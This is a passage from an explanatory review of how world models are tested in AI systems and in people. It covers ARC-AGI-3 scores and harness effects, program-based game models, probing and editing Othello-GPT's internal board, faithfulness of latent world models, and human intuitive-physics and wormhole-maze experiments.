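Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The human baseline was close to perfect and beat every model in every environment and on all three types of task. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the baseline was the 80th percentile of their scores, chosen to allow for people who made little effort, so it does not represent a typical participant. On a problem marked right or wrong, the baseline is a full score if about five or more of the 20 people succeed. If each person had a 50 percent chance of success,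 the baseline would be a full score on about 99 percent of such problems, while a model with the same ability and one attempt at each would be right on half of them. The real gap between people and models may therefore be much smaller than the gap in scores.

The way the models failed is more informative. People reset every environment at least once. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43, but o3 never reset only three. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. Repeating a series of moves with one change is a simple controlled experiment, and the models did it much less. They also often kept to a rule they had inferred during exploration even after the test contradicted it.

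Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that resetting causes better learning. A system that explores badly may still be able to build a model of the environment from good evidence, which a tester could check by giving it a recording of a person's exploration and then asking it the same questions. All five models tested are also several generations old.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven kinds of action. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones. The foundation had ten people try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished, so its statement that people can solve all the games means that some people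 can solve each one.

The score for each level compares the system with people who played the game for the first time:

level score = (actions people needed / actions the system needed)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. The human figure is roughly the median among those who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many actions scores 25 percent. The foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as people needed, so finishing a level at all earns about 4 percent. A total below 1 percent therefore means that a system finished hardly any levels, and not just that it was slow.

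The table gives scores on games that the foundation keeps private. The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

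| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

ARC Prize also runs a competition for systems that work offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won it in December with a score of 72.56 percent.

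In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so it does not understate human performance. Blind trial and error could not produce this result, so Astra must have worked out a good deal about each game from a few moves.

#### Why the setup matters

In the standard setup, only the notes the model selects carry over from one turn to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The adapted harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions, contained no game rules. It let Astra keep what it had already worked out, so Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right to attribute the difference in scores to the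 harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score in the standard setup may therefore reflect poor note-keeping rather than an inability to discover rules.

Trouble with the visual format could also have lowered the early scores. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and people no longer showed an advantage in efficiency. The text versions matched the originals only roughly, since some of the puzzles are essentially spatial. But the ARC Prize Foundation points out that a harness built for such games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one of them, so the model could evidently read the grid well enough to play that game.

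### Weights, notes and programs

A network's weights do not change while it plays. They may contain a lot about games in general, but if a game is really new, the system has to learn its particular rules by playing. It must keep what it learns in its notes, its earlier reasoning or its files, or work the rules out again each time.

In the standard setup only the notes carry over, so Astra must have relied heavily on them. ARC Prize found that they were compact and almost algebraic. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Others recorded how the controls worked and which moves to make next. These notes describe states and transitions, although a tester would still have to show that Astra's choices depended on those descriptions. A direct test would be to change one rule in the notes and check whether Astra's next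 moves change to match.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that Astra builds symbolic world models, which he has long argued AI needs. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and regrets that so little is known about how the system works.

#### A model written as a program

Some systems write their model as code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness in which a language model writes a program to simulate the game:

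(predicted observation, new state) = P(state, observation, action).

The harness runs the program on every move made so far and lists the wrong predictions. It can also use the program to search for a series of moves that reaches a goal. When the system plays those moves, the harness stops at the first one whose result differs from the prediction. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 percent with an ordinary coding harness and 99.2 percent with Schema.

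A written program is much easier to examine than a network. In one game, Claude Opus 4.8 worked without the check against past moves, and one revision of its program improved predictions on the current level but lowered agreement with the whole history from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. A bag of heuristics could grow this way, with each repair fitting only the latest cases. With the check, the final program reproduced 99.6 percent of the history.

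The language model revised the program to fit past moves, so correct predictions in a new place are better evidence than agreement with those moves. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra learned after about 2,600 actions that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. Roughly 25,000 actions later it reached a different ice maze, added the new layout to its program and found a 38-move route. Every move had the result the program predicted. Zeng and colleagues chose this example, so it does not show how often such reuse succeeds, but a memorised route could not have produced this success.

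The program is strong evidence that the whole system has a model. It is also evidence that the language model can work out rules from what it observes, since it wrote the program. It is weaker evidence that the network itself represents the state of the game, because the computer does the simulating and searching. On one level, Opus 4.8 had a program that passed all 252 checks, but without the search tool it needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. Much of the efficiency on that level came from an ordinary search algorithm. A test of the network itself would have it predict the results of new moves without running code.

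Such a model can also be written in prose rather than code. On the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 percent with the program and 58.8 percent when Zeng and colleagues replaced it with prose notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that combined the two forms. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and its best version scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard.

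### Practice on similar games

A system may learn quickly because prior practice lets it recognise a familiar kind of game and apply what it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this possibility seriously, and has published a lookup table that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. This is one reason to give more weight to Astra's scores on the withheld games than to Schema's 99.2 percent on the public ones. The withheld games also have deliberately different rules.

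Even if the games are withheld, a developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on those. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, which represent colors as numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 used the correct color for each number in its written reasoning, though nobody had told it which number stood for which color.

Earlier practice weakens the evidence for some claims more than for others. In the public game LS20, for example, the player has to change a symbol until it matches a target. A system that had practised on hundreds of lock-and-key games might guess this goal at once, so its speed would be poor evidence that it can learn unfamiliar environments in general. It would still have to find out where the obstacles are and what each control does, and keep track of both, so efficient play could be good evidence that it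 had built a model of this particular game. People have also practised on other games, and we still say that they learn the new one.

A more basic limitation of ARC-AGI-3 as a test of models is that the only goal it sets is winning. A tester could combine it with the other two tests by stopping the system halfway through a game, changing one rule to the opposite of what similar games would suggest, and setting a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or visiting every cell of one color exactly once. A system that relied on recognising the game would tend to keep following the familiar rule. One that had built a model from its own observations should correct that rule after its first wrong prediction and use the rest of the model to pursue the new goal.

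## Checking inside the network that the prediction came from a model

Most of the tests so far judge a network by what it predicts or does, and researchers disagree about whether this is enough. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by a network's internal activity rather than its accuracy. They observe that arguments about world models are usually about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to new situations.

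Vafa and colleagues judge networks by their behaviour instead. Their network trained on championship Othello games did well on next-move tests and on probes for the board, but usually failed after a few random detours. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, take this to mean that a network can score almost perfectly on both tests while probably memorising statistics of its training games. If they are right, reading a correct board from a network does not show what it will do in an unusual game.

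The main reason to look inside the network is that different mechanisms can produce the same answers (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*). Internal tests can show where a prediction came from, and behavioural tests show how far the network's success extends.

### Two routes from the world to the model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider a network that receives data about a world, turns the data into internal activity, and turns that activity into an output. They say the network contains a world model if a simple function can read the model's state from the activity, and that state matches what somebody would get from the world directly.

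```
data  ───→  internal activity  ───→  output
  ↑                 │
  │                 ↓
world  ─────────→ model
```

Two ways of getting from the world to the model must give the same result. On the five-cell strip, the model is a number from 1 to 5. Somebody can get the number by looking at the strip, which is the bottom arrow, or by giving the network the string of moves and reading the number from its activity. Real networks satisfy the definition only approximately.

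The function that reads the activity is usually a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. The probe has to be simple so that the network, not the probe, does the computation. The function from the world to the model also has to be simple, or at least something a person could describe. Otherwise a researcher could call almost any pattern in the activity a model of something.

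Even with simple functions, a network can satisfy the diagram for uninteresting reasons. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore add further conditions.

### Models that were already in the data

A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it from the data. The strip fails this condition because the token's position is a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe could find it without any network. The strip would be a better test if a token that tried to move past an end stayed where it was. The effect of a move would then depend on the token's current position, and a linear probe on the raw moves would make mistakes.

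Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give an example from language. Researchers can represent words as lists of numbers in which one direction separates male from female terms and another links countries to their capitals. Simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear version of these relationships, so finding them doesn't show that a network has extracted a sophisticated model from text. Linear probes can also read the locations of places and the dates of events from language models, and it would take more work to find out whether the models learned this information or the word counts already contained it.

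Their other example is a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. Suppose the hidden state of a system consists of n numbers and changes by a fixed, smooth rule, while an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, so five readings of its horizontal position should be enough. A network trained to predict the next reading might have activity that mirrors the pendulum's full state, but this would be less remarkable than it seems because the readings already contained that state.

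Planetary orbits raise the same problem, because the velocity can be calculated from two successive positions. The remedy is to run the same probe on the raw data, as Internò and colleagues did when they compared forces read from the positions with forces read from the network.

### Models that the task requires

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the network's output. (This sense of the word is unrelated to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) We would expect a network trained to judge whether a review is positive to represent the answer internally, but that representation is not emergent, because the answer can be read from the output.

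On the strip, a network trained on random legal moves should give every legal move the same probability. Its output shows whether the token is at the left end, at the right end or in between. An internal detector for the ends would not be emergent, but an internal representation of the exact cell would be, because the correct output is the same for cells 2, 3 and 4. A tester who probes for position should therefore report the accuracy on these three cells separately.

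### Checking how much the probe contributes

A powerful probe may learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language network. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on parts of speech and its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

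| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the 1,000-unit probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe can memorise nearly anything. ELMo's first two layers also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

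*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. This is slightly too strong, because a selective probe may still be reading something that was plain in the input. Testing the probe on a network with random weights, which only scrambles the data, is a useful further control, as it was in the surprise tests on video networks.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

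The best-known search for an internal world model used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, so the current board is hard to work out from a list of moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of squares, such as "A4", without the rules or any picture of the board. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorised whole games, they trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves.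 On games it had never seen, this copy's predictions were illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error in any layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
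| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The probe's hidden layer hardly improved its accuracy on the network with random weights. The probe therefore could not work out the board by itself from moves scrambled by those weights, and its low error of 1.7 percent on Othello-GPT must be due in large part to what Othello-GPT had learned.

Unlike in the later study by Vafa and colleagues, the probe did much worse on the championship network, with an error more than five times as high. That network, trained on only about 112,000 games, also predicted an illegal move 5 percent of the time. In this experiment, the probe's higher error was already some sign of the weakness that the behavioural tests exposed.

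#### Black and white, or mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe could tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99.6 percent accuracy. A linear probe for black and white reached only 75 percent. Such poor results had suggested that Othello-GPT represented the board in a complicated way, but they arose because whether a disc is black depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two in the required way.

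A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a model, because the network may represent the same state in different terms. Even a successful probe could get many squares right from whether each disc was placed on an odd- or even-numbered move, without following any changes of color. The rise in accuracy from 91 percent after the first layer to 99.6 percent after the seventh is better evidence that Othello-GPT tracks these changes.

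### Editing the board

A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. They list three requirements for a representation: it carries information about something, it influences behaviour in a task-relevant way, and it can be wrong. An ordinary probe tests only the first requirement.

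Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *causal* if it determines at least some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found that the activity of a single unit indicated whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the unit's value, the network wrote positive or negative text depending on the value they chose. This world model is causal but incomplete, because it controls the tone of the review but not the exact characters.

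A thought experiment in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how to test Othello-GPT. Suppose an unseen listener calls out legal moves in your game of Othello, and you then find two kinds of seeds in a grid that exactly matches your board. You would probably conclude that the listener was using the seeds to keep track of the game. You could be more confident if you moved a seed and the calls changed to fit the new arrangement.

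Li, Hopkins and colleagues gave Othello-GPT part of a game, chose a square, and edited the network's activations until the probe read a different state there, without changing the list of moves. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Half of the 2,000 test cases used boards that no legal game could reach.

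| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The error counts make the results look worse than they are, because they count each mistake twice. The number of predictions equals the number of legal moves, so whenever the network includes an illegal move, it also leaves out a legal one. At most 6 percent of the reachable boards and 3 percent of the unreachable ones can have had any mistakes.

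This prediction distinguishes a network that uses a board from one that works directly from the list of moves, because we would not expect the second to predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The unreachable boards are especially informative because the network could not have learned the answers from any training game. They also take the network's activity outside its usual range, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend when testing for causality.

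The edit might also have acted directly on the predictions, raising or lowering the probability of particular moves. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence against this with a simpler edit. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activity in every layer. Which moves this should allow or forbid depends on the surrounding discs, so an edit that directly favored certain moves would often be wrong. Their edits left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's color and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

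#### Limits of the edits

Li, Hopkins and colleagues had to repeat their edit in several layers because, in one example, when they edited only one layer, the next layer changed the disc back. Large, repeated edits can disturb a network in other ways, so a tester should also run two controls. The first is to make random changes of the same size, which should not produce the legal moves of the edited board. The second is to edit squares that don't affect the legal moves, which should leave the predictions unchanged.

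Othello-GPT seems to combine its board with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first read the whole board correctly. Near the end of a game most empty squares may be legal, so a rough rule could be enough. Edits to the board still worked in the second half of a game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that a world model may explain only part of a system's behaviour.

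#### Swapping and removing activity

Activation patching is one intervention that does not depend on a probe. A tester runs a network on two inputs and copies part of its activity from one run to the other. Millière and Buckner's example uses the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". If copying one component's activity from the France run makes the network complete the Germany prompt with "Paris", that component carries information the answer depends on.

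On the strip, a tester could take the network's activity on a string that ends in cell 3 and copy it into the network's run on a string that ends in cell 2. If the copied activity represents the position and the network uses it, the network should start to accept "left, left". An advantage of this test is that the network produced the inserted activity itself. But a transformer can still use the original moves, so the swap might fail only because the tester copied too little.

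Researchers can also switch off units, which is called ablation, but the results are harder to interpret because one unit often contributes to several representations. A more precise method removes or reverses only the information about one property that a linear probe can find. Researchers used this method to make a language model represent a word as inside or outside a relative clause, and the model made more or fewer errors in matching verbs to subjects, as linguistic theory predicted.

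### A board worked out by local rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but not how it produces that representation. In 2024, researchers who examined its individual units concluded that it probably works out the board with many local rules, such as the earlier rule about A4, B4 and C4, though they could not rule out that it also uses a more general procedure.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they built a decision tree that predicts the unit's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs that have just changed color. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers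 replaced units of this kind with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the units.

They also tested particular rules. A move is often legal because of one specific line of discs, so they switched off the units that responded to that line. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different line made the same move legal. The units therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but the probability usually did not fall that far without them, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

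Only some of these rules are heuristics. A rule that predicts the color of a disc from a few moves is a heuristic, because it can be wrong about the board. But a unit that responds when one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine" correctly applies the rules of Othello to those squares. Its response depends on the state of the board, so it is evidence for a model rather than an alternative to one.

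#### Evidence of shared structure

Later work has looked for structure shared by these local rules. An ordinary probe uses 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that learns one set of vectors for squares, another for states, and a matrix that records which state goes with which square. It was about 99 percent accurate with 56,582 adjustable numbers, while the ordinary probe used 98,304.

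We learn little about Othello-GPT from most of that saving. Three probabilities that add up to one need only two independent numbers, so the ordinary probe could also drop a third of its directions and need only 65,536 parameters. The remaining saving is about 14 percent. More interestingly, the vectors for the squares formed a surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible. Edits based on the new probe also worked almost perfectly, even for several squares at once, but the researchers tried a range of strengths for each test case, so the results show that a suitable edit exists, not that one fixed strength would always work.

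In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line change color. In another, players remove trapped discs, and different moves are legal. Probes trained on standard Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in either variant almost as well as probes trained on that variant. The networks had apparently learned one representation of the board and used it under different rules. The researchers also found activity that represented which game was being played. By changing it, they could control which rules the network applied to an opening possible in both games.

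In another experiment, the two games had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two boards were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised the average to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. So the network had learned the same arrangement under both sets of names, though it may have learned it separately for each.

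*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several language models, and Chawla and colleagues cite it as evidence that the original finding holds for other kinds of network.

#### Whether a set of rules can be a model

A large set of local rules may not count as a model, partly because a model should be compact. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes the world models behind human understanding as "compressed, simulatable models". A person who learns how discs change color can apply the rule anywhere on the board, while Othello-GPT seems to have learned many versions of it for particular squares.

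However, the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg concerns what the activity represents and how it affects the output, not how the network calculated it. Othello-GPT also has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, as a person would. That would take about one layer per move, and a game can have 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Combining many partial clues at once may be close to the best it can do.

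There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the current board and uses that representation to predict moves, even if the process that produces it is untidy. There is much less evidence that it has a general rule for how a move changes the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says it has a model of both the board and the rules, which is more than the edits support.

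A tester could separate these claims by training a new network on games in which nobody captures along a certain diagonal in one corner. A network with a general rule should get the board right the first time such a capture occurs, while one with only local rules should get it wrong. Leaving out the games that began with C5 did not test this, because games with other openings could still contain captures all over the board.

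Cao and colleagues looked for the rules more directly, by giving Othello-GPT games that contained an illegal move. Linear probes on its activity could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing and moves out of turn. A simpler measure, which needed no labelled examples, compared how much the activity changed from move to move before and after a given point. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The network's activity therefore reflects violations of the rules, but Cao and colleagues did not edit that activity, so we don't know from their work whether the network uses this information.

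### Predicting the next state inside the network

Othello-GPT processes the full list of moves again every turn, so its internal board is more like a picture of the current position than a model that steps from one position to the next. Some agents contain a separately trained world model that has to update its own state at each step. Like V-JEPA, such a model has an encoder and a predictor, but its predictor also takes the agent's action as input.

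Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call such a model *faithful* if encoding and then predicting gives the same result as letting the world move and then encoding:

predict(encode(before), action) = encode(after).

On the strip, the state the model predicts for a move right from cell 3 should equal the state it encodes after the token has reached cell 4. The model must also encode different states of the world differently, because otherwise a model that gave every cell the same code would pass.

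To measure faithfulness, the researchers let a model predict many steps ahead without new observations. They compared the predicted states with the states the model later encoded from real observations, and calculated how much of the variation in the encoded states the predictions explained. A perfect model scores 100 percent however far ahead it predicts. The researchers applied this measure, which they call latent rollout consistency, to three systems on simple control tasks. In one task, CartPole, an agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright. One of the systems, TD-MPC2, learns its world model partly from rewards, together with a controller that chooses actions. Another, LeWorldModel, learns only to predict, and a separate planner uses its predictions.

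| System and input on CartPole | Consistency after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true states | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and the starting velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, true states | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, one image and the starting velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

You can't tell from reward which system predicts well. With images, TD-MPC2's predictions were almost useless after 30 steps, yet it got nearly as much reward as before. LeWorldModel predicted far better but got much less reward. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on true states, reward and consistency had no clear relationship across 30 tasks (rank correlation −0.11).

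To find out where TD-MPC2's success came from, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and had a planner rely on the predictor alone. When consistency was high, the planner did as well as the original controller. When the system had learned CartPole or a similar pendulum task from images, consistency was close to zero and the reward fell sharply, because the removed parts had been compensating for a poor predictor.

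Probes can miss this kind of failure. In one demonstration, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the encoding perfect and added errors to the predicted transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but consistency and reward both fell. In another, they kept the transitions exact and added errors to the encoding. Consistency collapsed, but the probes remained accurate and the reward could stay high.

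LeWorldModel with true states had a consistency of 99.9 percent after 30 steps and earned a good reward on CartPole. The paper's summary is therefore too sweeping in stating that none of the systems solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. The statement better describes the systems that learned from images. Even among these, TD-MPC2 with one image and the starting velocities had a consistency of about 80 percent after ten steps, so it may have a model good enough for short plans.

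## Deciding how much error a model-builder may make

People would fail a test for having a world model if it required perfect predictions. Adults make large, regular mistakes about how a ball will roll and where things are in a maze they have just learned, yet they can still catch balls and find their way around. A tester therefore has to decide how many errors, and what kind, are compatible with having a model.

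### Where people think a ball will go

A ball that rolls out of a curved tube onto a flat table travels in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked 47 students, 32 of whom had taken a physics course, to draw the path. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33 percent drew a curve when the tube was C-shaped and 51 percent when it was a spiral. Some said the tube gave the ball a curving momentum that would gradually fade, much as medieval scholars thought a moving body carries an "impetus".

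This looks like a wrong model that people apply consistently, but they do not apply it to everything. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, showed 80 students a spiral tube and had them draw the paths that a ball and a stream of water would take on leaving it. Both paths should be straight. Fifty-three students were right about the water and only 31 about the ball.

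A second experiment, with 81 students, added a bullet fired from a rifle with a curved barrel. Only 28 students were right about all three, while 23 were right about the water and the bullet but wrong about the ball. Solving the familiar problems first did not help. The researchers suggest that people first look for a similar case in memory and, if they find none, fall back on general beliefs about motion, which are often wrong. A network that worked this way would have something like a lookup table backed up by a faulty model.

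People's answers also depend on how the experimenter asks. In 1994 Cooke and Breedin found that the display and the form of response affected both predictions and explanations, and they saw little evidence that an impetus theory played a significant role. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985), adults were better at picking the correct path when they saw the ball moving. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were also more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it left the tube. The drawings alone would therefore underestimate what people can do.

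### Whether people simulate

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which runs rough simulations like the software in a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, a person would imagine it several times with the blocks in slightly different positions, because nobody sees their positions exactly. Even someone with correct physics would then make mistakes, such as calling a stable tower unstable because it fell in six of ten simulations. This model fitted people's answers in five tasks and reproduced several illusions and biases.

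Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that simulation explains only part of physical reasoning. For example, we don't have to work out how water moves to know that it will stay in a sealed bottle however hard someone shakes it. The curved-tube drawings are also hard to explain as noisy simulation, because noise should scatter the predicted paths on both sides of the straight line instead of bending them all the same way.

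In 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found an even more awkward error. People who watched videos of physical scenes consistently rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Somebody who judges by counting simulations should not do this, because

share of runs with both A and B ≤ share of runs with A.

A person who ran a separate small batch of simulations for each question might break the rule occasionally, but not on average. People therefore seem to use something besides simulation, at least when estimating probabilities. The dispute helps us judge networks because it separates two kinds of error. We would expect an accurate model with imperfect information to make errors scattered around the right answer, but regular errors in one direction need another explanation.

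### Shortcuts through an impossible maze

In *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), Warren, Rothman and colleagues had 39 people walk through a virtual hedge maze to learn where eight objects were. For 20, the maze contained two "wormholes", invisible points where the scene turned by 90 degrees and the walker appeared in a different corridor. No consistent flat map can represent such a maze. The other 19 learned an ordinary version.

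Both groups learned the objects' locations about equally quickly, and the group with wormholes used them to shorten 84 percent of the relevant trips. The experimenters then tested ten people from each group on shortcuts. When the walker reached one object, the hedges vanished, and the walker had to head straight for where another object should be.

People missed the true direction by an average of 4 degrees in the ordinary maze and 37 degrees in the wormhole maze. The second figure is close to the 45 degrees that Warren and colleagues expected if people relied on the route through the wormhole. The direction from one object to another should also be the opposite of the direction back, but in the wormhole maze people's answers were off from this by about 75 degrees. None of these people reported noticing anything strange, and only one of the 11 people in a second experiment did.

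Warren and colleagues conclude that people learn a "labelled graph", a network of places with rough distances and angles attached to the paths, rather than fitting everything into one coordinate system. Their main statistical comparison was with an undistorted map, so a single distorted map might explain some of the results. The maze was also self-contradictory, so contradictory beliefs about it were partly a sign of accurate learning. But the experiment shows that people can find efficient routes without noticing that their knowledge is inconsistent. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that a network has no model of a city just because its routes do not fit on one map.

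### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". But when researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, so that the shape of his throat would not limit him, he still did not learn its grammar. This makes it more reasonable to think that he lacked the competence.

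Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network misclassify it. When researchers designed changes that would fool networks with a simulated retina in front, the altered photographs also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** One network labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with networks more often than chance would predict.
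- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy collapses. Networks declined gradually on the same pieces, which researchers had selected in experiments on people. On pieces selected for networks, their accuracy collapsed too.

Another of Firestone's examples is less helpful for judging a particular network. Many image networks classified a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the object, and these networks classified objects by shape. This shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks already had that competence.

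Some differences between networks and people remain even after a fair test. Nine image networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. The best network failed to learn one such problem from a million examples, while people needed six. Blurred vision, missing labels and pictures tailored to people could not explain this, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference. Those networks are long out of date, but researchers can still use the same method to rule out other explanations.

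The distinction applies to successes as well as failures. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup partly because of the format, and the skin-lesion network succeeded because of rulers in the images. But a defender could blame the format for every failure, and a sceptic could suspect a hidden cue behind every success, so anyone who offers such an explanation should name the obstacle or cue and predict what will happen without it. If a network still fails after the tester removes every obstacle its defenders named, it probably lacks the model.

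### Choosing a standard

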